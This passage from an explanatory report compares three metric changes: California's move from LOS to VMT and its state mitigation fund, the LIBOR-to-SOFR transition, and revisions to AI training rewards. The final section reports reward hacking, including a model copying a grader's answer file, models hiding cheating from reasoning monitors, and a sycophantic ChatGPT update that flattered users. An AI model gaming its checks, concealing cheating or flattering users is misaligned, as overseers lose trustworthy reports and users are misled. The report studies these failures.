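OPR, now the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation (LCI), published the rules for calculating payments on June 30, 2026. Under LCI's *Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled Mitigation Program Guidance* (2026), a city first works out how many miles a project needs to offset. If it chooses to use the fund, the state housing department sets the payment. Once the money is in the fund, the duty to mitigate those miles is complete. The department pools the payments and uses them to fill the last gap in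 the budgets of affordable housing projects.

The price of a mile is the subsidy an affordable home needs divided by the daily miles the state credits it with saving. If a home needs $68,000 and the state credits it with 17 miles a day, each daily mile costs $4,000. The final guidance adds 3% for administration, according to Allen Matkins' *Final Guidance Issued for AB 130 Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026).

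*AB 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program Guidance* (2026), from the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation, gives the example of a developer who wants to build 100 homes in Milpitas, near San Jose. Each resident would drive 13.74 miles a day, and the limit, 15% below the county average, is 11.33. With 3.06 people per home, the excess is (13.74 − 11.33) × 3.06 × 100, or about 738 miles a day. At $4,891 per daily mile, the developer would pay $3,609,558, or about $36,000 per home.

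That bill depends heavily on the forecast. If the developer's consultant could justify an estimate 5% lower, the excess would fall to about 527 miles and the payment to about $2.6 million. Saving about $1 million gives the developer a strong incentive to look for a favorable model, so VMT may be as easy to manipulate as Oregon's transport department found LOS to be.

Highway projects can use the fund too. In April 2026 the draft price in most regions was between $2,000 and $4,000 per daily mile, Allen Matkins reported. In Manville's example, 20 new freeway lane miles induced about 100 million miles of driving a year. Offsetting all of it at those prices would cost roughly $550 million to $1.1 billion. An agency doesn't have to pay that much. If it cannot feasibly mitigate a project's harm, it can still approve the project as long as it explains why the benefits outweigh the harm.

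### Does an affordable home cancel out someone else's driving?

Noonan argues that building affordable housing does not reduce total driving. He says it has its own sources of money, so building more of it does not stop anyone from building market-rate homes, and the added households drive. He also doubts that the claimed reductions in driving meet the legal requirements for mitigation, since agencies assume them from averages and rarely measure driving afterward.

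LCI compares an affordable home with the market-rate home it thinks a developer would otherwise have built on the same site. Lower-income families own fewer cars and make fewer trips, so the affordable home produces less driving. Some commenters on the draft wanted LCI to instead compare a lower-income family in the new home with a similar family elsewhere in the region.

The choice of comparison matters a lot. Suppose a lower-income family would drive 15 miles a day if it lived in the new home and 24 if it lived elsewhere in the region, while a richer family would drive 32 and 40 miles in the same two cases.

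| What would happen without the fund (invented figures) | Daily miles saved by the affordable home |
|---|---|
| The richer family would live on the site, and only driving from the site counts | 32 − 15 = 17 |
| The lower-income family would live elsewhere | 24 − 15 = 9 |
| The site would stay empty, and the family is new to the region | 0 − 15 = −15 |
| Both families would live in the region either way, and simply trade places | (24 + 32) − (15 + 40) = 1 |

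The first row uses the state's method, the second uses the commenters', and the third reflects Noonan's objection. The last row is an attempt to account for everybody. In that row, the fund saves almost no driving, because the richer family drives more from its new address.

LCI replies that the commenters' method ignores how housing markets work, because another household will move into the home the lower-income family leaves. That is a fair point, but it also creates a problem for LCI's own method, since the richer family that doesn't get the site will live and drive somewhere too. LCI's legal argument is stronger. AB 130 required it to estimate the reduction associated with affordable housing, and environmental law allows an agency to choose a method that some experts dispute, as long as it has substantial evidence for that method.

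The evidence that lower-income households near transit drive less is fairly good. The Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's *AB 2552* (2026), an analysis of a bill to limit the fund, cites a 2014 study of more than 36,000 households. Two housing and transport groups that support the fund carried out the study, which found that lower-income households within a quarter mile of frequent transit drove nearly 50% less than those away from transit. Higher-income households near transit drove more than twice as much as the poorest ones there. But people without cars may choose to live near a station, so moving a family there might not halve its driving.

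Fehr & Peers add that the evidence is strongest in cities with good transit, and weaker and more mixed in suburbs and the countryside. The fund gives priority to places near transit or with little driving, which should help.

To get money from the fund, applicants must show that their housing project could not go ahead without it. Rents must then stay affordable for decades, which makes the building easier to monitor than a bus pass program. Developers who pay into the fund meet their obligation when they pay, before the housing is built. According to Fehr & Peers, a mitigation bank usually produces the reduction in driving before it sells the credit. LCI expects the wait for housing to be short because the money will go to projects that are nearly ready to build.

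### What builders and rural areas object to

During negotiations over AB 130, the California Building Industry Association warned that the fund could add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a home. LCI's Milpitas example, at $36,000 per home, suggests that the warning was realistic for some projects. The association then sponsored AB 2552, which the Assembly's housing committee took up in April 2026. The bill would let a city require a builder to pay into the fund only if no other mitigation was cheaper and the state had already confirmed savings from payments by transport projects.

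Affordable housing groups opposed the bill, arguing that the cheapest measure might not last as long as a building and that cities should be free to weigh durability as well as price. According to the committee's analysis, higher costs for homes in high-driving areas can also discourage sprawl, so making mitigation cheaper could weaken one of the main effects of VMT review.

The state calls the fund optional, but a builder can't use it unless the city agrees, as CEQA Developments' *AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) explains. Cities may find it awkward to refuse, though. Fehr & Peers cite a 2024 trial court decision that required an agency to give evidence for rejecting a mitigation measure, and they think a city without its own program may have to explain why the state's isn't feasible. LCI answers that a city can decline for many reasons, including cost.

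For now, few private builders face the choice, because the housing department is starting with projects that receive public money. LCI still has to turn its guidance into formal regulations, and AB 130 gives it until January 2028 to start.

The housing department also argues that most builders will never need the fund. The California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Mitigation Applicability for Planned and Permitted Housing* estimates that about 75 to 85 of every 100 planned or permitted homes need no VMT mitigation. Some are near transit or in low-driving areas. Others are exempt from environmental review, so they need no LOS or VMT analysis under it. The estimate is a good answer to the claim that VMT burdens housing in general, but it is little help to a builder whose projects all need mitigation.

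Those projects are mostly in suburbs and rural areas. In the 2018 survey, 15 planners said the switch was wrong for their area and described its main burden. Five of them said it put rural and suburban places at a disadvantage. Kittelson's *Five Years After SB 743* raises a related concern about fairness, that VMT review can make it harder to build homes people can afford, because land far from city centers tends to be cheaper.

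Rural governments have some options. Fehr & Peers list employer vanpools and better footpaths among the measures that can work there. A county can also study the driving from all its planned growth in the environmental report for its general plan, so that later projects that fit the plan don't each need a full analysis. It can also choose a threshold that suits local conditions, if it has the evidence. This last option helps rural builders most, but a county that sets a threshold every project can pass is no longer using VMT to discourage driving.

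## How did finance replace LIBOR, and what did it do differently?

California removed LOS from one kind of decision and let cities keep it for others, but financial regulators set out to end LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, everywhere. Lenders and traders used this interest rate to calculate payments on loans, bonds and derivatives. The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) cites an estimate that about $400 trillion of contracts once referred to it. The money at stake was much smaller, because most of these contracts were derivatives. A swap on $100 million of debt counts as $100 million toward that total, even though the parties exchange only interest.

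### A rate built from banks' estimates

*LIBOR* (Hou and Skeie, 2014) traces the rate to 1969, when the banker Minos Zombanakis arranged an $80 million loan to the Shah of Iran and tied the interest to the funding costs that a group of banks reported. A bank that lent at "LIBOR plus 2%" could expect to cover its costs whichever way rates moved. By the mid-1980s the banks that supplied the figures were also borrowing at LIBOR, so they had a reason to report low costs. The British Bankers' Association took over the rate in 1986 to formalize the process.

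Each business day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks without collateral. LIBOR had separate rates for different currencies and loan lengths. In late 2013 the dollar panel had 18 banks, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other ten. A bank could submit an estimate without having borrowed anything.

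Traders then built derivatives on the rate, such as swaps in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays LIBOR. Bailey (2017) gave the most common reasons for using LIBOR in *The future of LIBOR*, a speech he made as head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Others already used it, the alternatives were less established, and contracts based on those alternatives were harder to trade. He added that many users of derivatives only wanted to bet on, or protect themselves against, changes in general interest rates, and did not need a rate that included the risk of lending to banks. This is good evidence of lock-in, because people were choosing LIBOR for its popularity rather than for what it measured.

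### The scandal and the missing market

Suppose a bank among the middle ten lowers its answer from 5.40% to 5.30% and drops into the lowest four, which are discarded. A bank that answered 5.36% takes its place in the average, which therefore falls by (5.40 − 5.36) / 10 = 0.004 percentage points. If the first bank pays LIBOR on $10 billion of swaps, it saves $100,000 over three months.

The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, found that from at least mid-2005 Barclays' traders routinely asked the colleagues who submitted its rates for favors of this kind. From August 2007 to early 2009, senior managers also had the bank submit low rates, because a bank that reports high borrowing costs looks weak. The regulator announced a $200 million penalty against Barclays (CFTC, 2012). According to Hou and Skeie, Barclays and three other banks soon paid more than $3.5 billion in settlements with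 various authorities.

It is less clear how far the published rate was wrong. Kiff, writing for the International Monetary Fund, notes that LIBOR usually tracked similar rates closely, except just after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders because the judges had misdirected the juries. The court said there was ample evidence for a properly directed jury to convict Tom Hayes, the trader in the LIBOR case. But it held that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and that submitters typically picked a figure from a range. So a bank could favor its own traders without necessarily submitting a rate it believed to be false.

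Better supervision could deal with dishonest answers but not with a lack of transactions. After the financial crisis, banks largely stopped using short-term loans without collateral. For one combination of currency and loan length, Bailey said, about a dozen panel banks made fifteen qualifying transactions in 2016, although LIBOR came out every business day. Regulators had already tried to repair the rate by bringing in a new administrator and adding a rule that banks should use real transactions where they had any. The banks still had to rely on judgment for most submissions, and some left the panels.

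### A successor and a deadline

In November 2014 the Federal Reserve convened a group of private firms, the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), to find an alternative to dollar LIBOR. ARRC's *Minutes for the June 22, 2017 Meeting* (2017) record a unanimous vote for what became the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). SOFR measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with U.S. Treasury securities as collateral. The New York Fed calculates it from actual transactions and began publishing it in April 2018.

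Five weeks after the vote, Bailey said that the FCA would stop persuading or compelling banks to submit to LIBOR after 2021. According to the committee's closing report, ARRC (2023), most people had seen SOFR as insurance against something that might never happen, but this announcement convinced many that the switch was necessary. Bailey had in mind the precedent of a Swiss reference rate. It had been clear for some time that the rate would not survive, but serious work on replacing it began only when it had an end date. The 2020 deadline for VMT seems to have had a similar effect on California's cities.

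On March 5, 2021, the FCA announced end dates for all 35 versions of LIBOR, which covered five currencies and seven loan lengths (FCA, 2021). Banks would stop submitting rates for most versions at the end of 2021 but continue for the main dollar versions until June 30, 2023, so that many old contracts could run out. American regulators told banks to stop writing new dollar LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021.

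### What to do with the old contracts

A fallback clause specifies what happens if a contract's usual rate is unavailable. Lawyers had mostly written these clauses for an interruption of a few days. ARRC found these typical examples:

| Contract | What the old clause called for | Problem if LIBOR ended for good |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Ask banks for quotes | Banks would probably refuse, and the contract did not specify what came next |
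| Business loan | Ask banks, then use the prime rate or something close to it | Usually well above LIBOR |
| Floating-rate bond | Ask banks, then keep the last LIBOR | The rate would stop floating |
| Adjustable-rate mortgage | Let the holder of the loan choose a new rate | Often no rule for adjusting the lender's margin |

Amending a bond, or a loan with many lenders, generally required the consent of every bondholder or lender. In October 2020, ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, released a protocol that let firms avoid negotiating each derivatives contract separately. It added a SOFR fallback to the existing contracts between any two firms that signed it. The protocol had more than 13,500 signatories by the time of the March 2021 announcement, according to Mayer Brown's *FCA Announcement Helps LIBOR Transition for Derivatives to Pick Up Speed*.

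For new business loans, ARRC at first offered two kinds of clause. One left the parties to agree on a replacement for LIBOR later, and the other, called "hardwired", named the replacement in advance. In 2020 ARRC stopped recommending the first kind because it was harder to carry out. With that kind, thousands of borrowers and lenders would have had to negotiate at the same time, just before the deadline.

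That left old contracts with no workable clause. In March 2022 Congress passed a law for those under American law, now in the U.S. Code under *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)*. Contracts that named a usable replacement, such as the prime rate, kept it. For contracts that named none, or only called for a poll of banks, a SOFR-based rate chosen by the Federal Reserve applied automatically. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) explain that if a contract gave one person the power to choose the replacement, that person was protected from lawsuits for picking the Federal Reserve's rate, which also applied if they picked nothing.

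Congress could not rewrite contracts under foreign law. To give holders of those contracts more time, the FCA required LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing some rates in a "synthetic" form. These kept the LIBOR name but were calculated from a version of the new rate plus a fixed amount, without estimates from banks. Firms regulated in Britain could not use them in new contracts. Synthetic yen rates ended in 2022 and sterling rates in March 2024. LIBOR ended on September 30, 2024, when the administrator published the last three dollar rates.

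### One loan, before and after

SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because the lender holds collateral and gets the money back the next day. If contracts had switched from LIBOR to SOFR with no adjustment, lenders would have lost income. The official solution was to add a fixed spread to SOFR, which was 0.26161 percentage points for three-month LIBOR. The law firm Cassels explains that this was the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years, and that the March 2021 announcement set it permanently.

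A hypothetical $10 million loan charges three-month LIBOR plus 2%, under American law and with no fallback clause. Its rate resets on June 30, 2023, the day three-month LIBOR was last published, at 5.54543%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Libor Rates Set for Last Time, Closing Books on Five-Decade Run* (2023). The borrower pays interest based on that rate for three more months because, as the loan industry's association LSTA explains, a loan finished its current LIBOR period before switching. From the next reset, the loan uses Term SOFR, a forward-looking version of SOFR based on trading in SOFR derivatives, which this example assumes is 5.30%.

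| | Adjustment | Total rate, with the 2% margin | Interest for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last LIBOR period | None | 7.54543% | $188,636 |
| SOFR, official adjustment | 0.26161 | 7.56161% | $189,040 |
| SOFR, smaller adjustment | 0.10 | 7.40% | $185,000 |
| SOFR, no adjustment | None | 7.30% | $182,500 |

The official adjustment keeps the borrower's bill almost the same. But it is the median of past gaps between the two rates, which will not match the gap on any particular day, so either the borrower or the lender usually gains a little. For consumer loans, Congress softened this effect by starting with the actual gap on LIBOR's last day and moving to the official adjustment over a year.

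Borrowers who could negotiate often got a smaller adjustment than the official one. WilmerHale's *LIBOR Fallback to Prime May Increase Corporate Loan Costs* (2023) put the market standard at either 0.10 percentage points for both one-month and three-month loans, or 0.10 for one-month and 0.15 for three-month loans, and advised borrowers to resist the official values. In February 2023, less than five months before the deadline, about three-quarters of the $1.4 trillion American market in leveraged loans, which go to heavily indebted companies, had yet to switch. Bloomberg Law's *Scuffle in US Leveraged Loan Market Slows Down Libor Transition* (2023) attributed the delay to a dispute over the adjustment, which amounted to a fraction of a percentage point, although the choice of SOFR was already settled.

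### The bank risk that SOFR leaves out

Unlike SOFR, LIBOR rose when lending to banks became riskier. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls them fundamentally different rates for this reason in *No Way CSA* (2022). The difference matters most in a crisis. The gap between three-month dollar LIBOR and a nearly risk-free rate averaged less than 0.1 percentage points from 2005 to mid-2007, but passed 3.6 points after Lehman Brothers failed. If that happened again, a lender with the fixed adjustment would receive roughly $83,000 less per quarter on the $10 million loan than under LIBOR, while its own borrowing might cost more.

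Bailey answered that companies and homeowners gain nothing when they pay more because banks are in trouble. He also doubted that banks still needed the protection, since they no longer raised much money in the market LIBOR measured. The second point is stronger, because somebody has to bear the cost of a banking crisis, and it isn't obvious that it should always be the lender.

Some lenders wanted a replacement that still included bank risk, and several companies offered such "credit-sensitive" rates, including Ameribor and Bloomberg's BSBY. But these rates generally relied on the same sort of thin markets as LIBOR. In July 2023 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reviewed several and found that they did not meet key parts of its standards, although their administrators had obtained statements that they did. Bloomberg stopped publishing BSBY in November 2024. Regulators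 have discouraged credit-sensitive rates but not banned them, and American banks may still use one for loans if they judge it appropriate.

### How the two replacements differed

The financial regulators do not discuss roads, so the comparison with LOS is an inference. Unlike LOS, LIBOR had a publisher, so nobody could look up the rate once the FCA let the panel banks leave and stopped requiring publication. Anyone with the *Highway Capacity Manual* and a traffic count can work out an LOS grade, so California's legislature could change only the grade's legal effect. The FCA also needed help, because only Congress could deal with American contracts. But many panel banks wanted to stop submitting to LIBOR, whereas most California cities chose to keep LOS.

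Financial authorities also made a serious attempt to count what depended on the old rate. An international review in 2014 listed its uses, and ARRC later estimated that dollar LIBOR alone appeared in about $200 trillion of financial contracts. ARRC set up 12 working groups with more than 400 organizations. ARRC (2023) reported that in June 2023 a shared database held the new terms for about three-quarters of the LIBOR securities under American law. The count left out many commercial contracts outside finance. California seems to have had no comparable count of the plans and fees that used LOS, apart from surveys by researchers. Securities are easier to track than a clause in a city's general plan because they have identification numbers and owners who will complain if a payment is wrong.

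ARRC also tried to limit what would depend on the new rates. It recommended Term SOFR mainly for business loans and old contracts, because the rate relies on a derivatives market that could become too thin to support wider use. The company that publishes Term SOFR put these limits into its licenses. ARRC urged anyone using SOFR to name a replacement rate in the contract in case SOFR ends.

Regulators phased out new uses of LIBOR first, then ended existing ones. LOS is still used outside CEQA, where a complete ban would have been harder to justify because engineers use delay to time traffic signals.

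The two transitions differed most in how they treated existing commitments. Congress changed the rate in existing contracts and added a fixed adjustment to make up the difference, while California left cities' plans and fees as they were. A fixed adjustment was possible because SOFR and LIBOR both measure the cost of borrowing money and usually move together. Even so, ARRC says the switch took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work. VMT and LOS measure different things, so no fixed number can convert a junction's LOS grade of D into miles per resident. A city that moves its developer fees from LOS to VMT therefore has to decide again who should pay, and for what.

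## How are AI training rewards revised once people depend on the result?

An AI company can change a reward signal without holding a hearing or amending anyone's contract. But it can't calculate in advance how the change will affect the model's behavior, and people may come to rely on that behavior before the company understands what it has trained.

### From a judgment to a behavior

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers, written by people or other models. Then it has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it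 follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

A computer can check some parts of a model's work, such as whether a program passes its tests, but helpfulness is harder to check. Developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read. Its scores are a proxy for people's choices, which are themselves a proxy for what would help a user.

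### How far can a developer push the score?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how Goodhart's law affects reward models. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimized language models for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

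In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As *n* grows, the chosen answers differ more from what the model would normally write. The researchers measured this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and called its square root *d*. They found that the gain in true quality over the starting model follows a simple curve:

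quality = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* is how fast quality rises at first, and *b* is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1.

| Divergence, *d* | Answers to choose from, *n* | True quality, *d*(1 − 0.1*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | more than anyone could generate | 0 |

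Quality peaks where *d* equals *a*/(2*b*), which is 5 here, and is back to its starting level at 10. The reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the peak.

These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative. The largest best-of-n test used 60,000 answers, which gives a *d* of about 3.2. A worse reward model has a larger *b*, and if *b* were 0.25, quality would peak at a *d* of 2, or about 150 answers. With reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, quality follows a slightly different formula, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), but it again rises and then falls.

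Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models and more comparisons helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. Since these experiments treated another model's score as the truth, they are better evidence of how the problem develops than of how large it would be in a product that people use.

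Developers can also train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve with this method. Correcting for the known tendency to favor long answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

### Programs that pass the test

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. This can also happen with code, which seems to offer a more reliable reward because a developer can run a program and see whether it works.

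Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, a model had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for a related model that had the same initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

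Closing off the shortcuts reduced exploits by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks. Once the answer file was gone, o3 solved the log task without cheating. This suggests that a developer revising a reward can fix the test and keep the rest. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did cheat on harder versions.

More recent results on hard tasks are less encouraging. In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui tested coding models on difficult repairs to large open-source programs, after removing the answers from the test environment. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Gui thinks the models learned this habit from earlier training environments that leaked answers, but this is an inference from their behavior, since Gui did not observe that training. If Gui is right, a developer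 who repairs the environment still has to deal with a model that learned from the broken one.

Cheating also makes it harder to tell what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

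A developer could penalize any cheating it finds, but that also changes the reward, and the model may learn to hide its cheating. Models did this when developers trained them against monitors of their written reasoning, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly. If a later model seemed to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

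Rogero also describes a more promising method: telling the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the reward. A model that exploits the reward is then following instructions, and seems less likely to learn broader habits of deception. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work has found gaps in the method. Findings conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often, though Rogero finds that their ways of cheating are becoming more sophisticated.

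### The update that flattered its users

Many ChatGPT users are not programmers, and they encounter a reward's flaws in conversation. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

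A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. In the invented example below, a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With the higher weight on ratings, training makes flattery more likely, although the main signal still gives the honest answer a higher score.

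The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that uses them. The expert testers were more useful because they were not applying the same measure.

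OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over bad behavior even if its metrics looked good. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a click, but it takes longer to measure, so a developer would take longer to discover that it was a bad choice.

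OpenAI, the company responsible, wrote both accounts and did not state in either how much each change contributed. But it had little reason to falsely admit that its own testers' doubts were right and that it launched anyway.

### Why the goblins came back

OpenAI could undo the April update because it had a recent version to go back to. A reward's effects are harder to undo once it has influenced several generations of models, as the company found when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins.

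Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so Nerdy responses used the word nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses.

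OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of goblins also became more common when that personality was off. The company thinks the habit spread because it reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training. A model could then learn the habit from an earlier model's text, even without the reward.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered out training examples that mentioned the creatures. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5 on data containing many such mentions. Employees who tried the new model found that it often mentioned goblins, and the company had to add an instruction to avoid them.

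Goblins are harmless, and odd enough to be easy to count. A slight tendency to agree with the user could spread in the same way and be much harder to find. The next model also depended on the old reward, a kind of dependence that traffic grades don't have. It had taken the reward's results as an input, and it kept the habit after OpenAI removed the reward.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option.

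*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had spent a lot of time learning to prompt it and had built their routines around its answers. One wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Appeals to users' rights were also more common in posts with complaints about losing the choice of model, though this doesn't show that the lack of choice caused the protest.

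The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts therefore show what some users depended on, but not how many felt that way. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found expressions of attachment in more of the Japanese posts it examined (78.4%) than the English ones (38.2%).

OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from the protest directly shaped its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to the company, some paying users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in 2025, so that could mean several hundred thousand people. The share was presumably higher among paying customers, for whom OpenAI had restored the model.

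Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users objected again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests that research on AI companions would explain the protest more as grief over a lost attachment than as a judgment that the new model was less capable. It also mentions one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would mean that the training reward contributed to the protest.

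The protests are good evidence that people can come to depend on a trained behavior, but they don't show which reward produced the behavior people missed. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and the version people defended in August was not the flattering update from April, which lasted only a few days. OpenAI does not describe a similar campaign to save that update. Users had little time to build habits around it, while GPT-4o had been available for 15 months by August. The rollback also returned them to a version they already knew, which may be another reason they accepted it.

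The resistance extends beyond GPT-4o. In November 2026, after OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

Other companies' software also depended on GPT-4o. After removing the model from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it available through its API, which lets other programs use its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that their plugins may stop working when GPT-4o and its smaller version leave the API in January 2027. If OpenAI keeps to that date, software developers will have kept access to GPT-4o 11 months longer than ChatGPT users.

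### From clicks to watch time

Recommendation systems had similar problems before chatbots were common. YouTube once ranked videos largely by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles, and in 2012 it began to favor watch time. Suppose a misleading video gets 1,000 clicks but people leave after 20 seconds, while an honest one gets 400 clicks and people stay for five minutes. The misleading video ranks higher by clicks, but the honest one ranks higher by watch time, with about 33 hours compared with 5.6. Anyone who had built a business on clicks had to make a different kind of video after the change.

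Watch time is still a proxy, because people can spend hours on videos they later regret, and a company that sells advertising gains from those hours either way. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) notes that YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, with more than 70% of views coming from recommendations. Over the same years, critics accused it of promoting disturbing children's videos and political extremism. Much of the evidence cited against YouTube is journalism that can't separate the effect of the watch-time goal from the effect of hosting such videos at all.

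### Writing down what a system optimizes

Outsiders had trouble judging YouTube's choice partly because they couldn't see what else the company had considered, or what would make it reconsider. To address this, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document, called a Reward Report, that records what a system optimizes, why its designers chose that goal, and what evidence would count against the choice. The designers update it as they change the system or learn how it behaves in use. The earlier white paper also recommended that regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups be able to examine these reports.

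Traffic is one of their examples. They wrote a report for Project Flow, a research project that uses reinforcement learning to control simulated traffic. They also describe how routing apps helped jam the suburban roads of Los Gatos, California, by sending drivers along the same shortcut. An app that minimized fuel instead of arrival time could send drivers another way, even with the same traffic model.

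A report for a system that controls the signals at a junction might include entries like these, which are invented:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the system optimize? | Average delay per person |
| What else did the designers consider? | Delay per vehicle; total emissions |
| What information does it leave out? | People waiting to cross on foot |
| What would count against the choice? | Longer waits at crossings; more traffic on nearby streets |
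| When should the city review it? | After six months, or if traffic rises by 5% |

LOS had no equivalent of the last two rows, and even under VMT, most California cities don't check how much driving a finished development causes. A written review date would at least give someone a reason to check.

Changing such a system's goal may become easier. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a signal controller for one simulated junction by having a language model compare short stretches of traffic. They told the language model in ordinary English how to balance the number of vehicles against carbon emissions. A reward model learned from its choices, and the controller learned from the reward model. Each time the reward model changed, they rescored all the stored traffic data so that it remained useful. A city could in principle change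 its priorities by rewriting a sentence and retraining. But the controller has not been tested with real drivers, who may change their routes in response.

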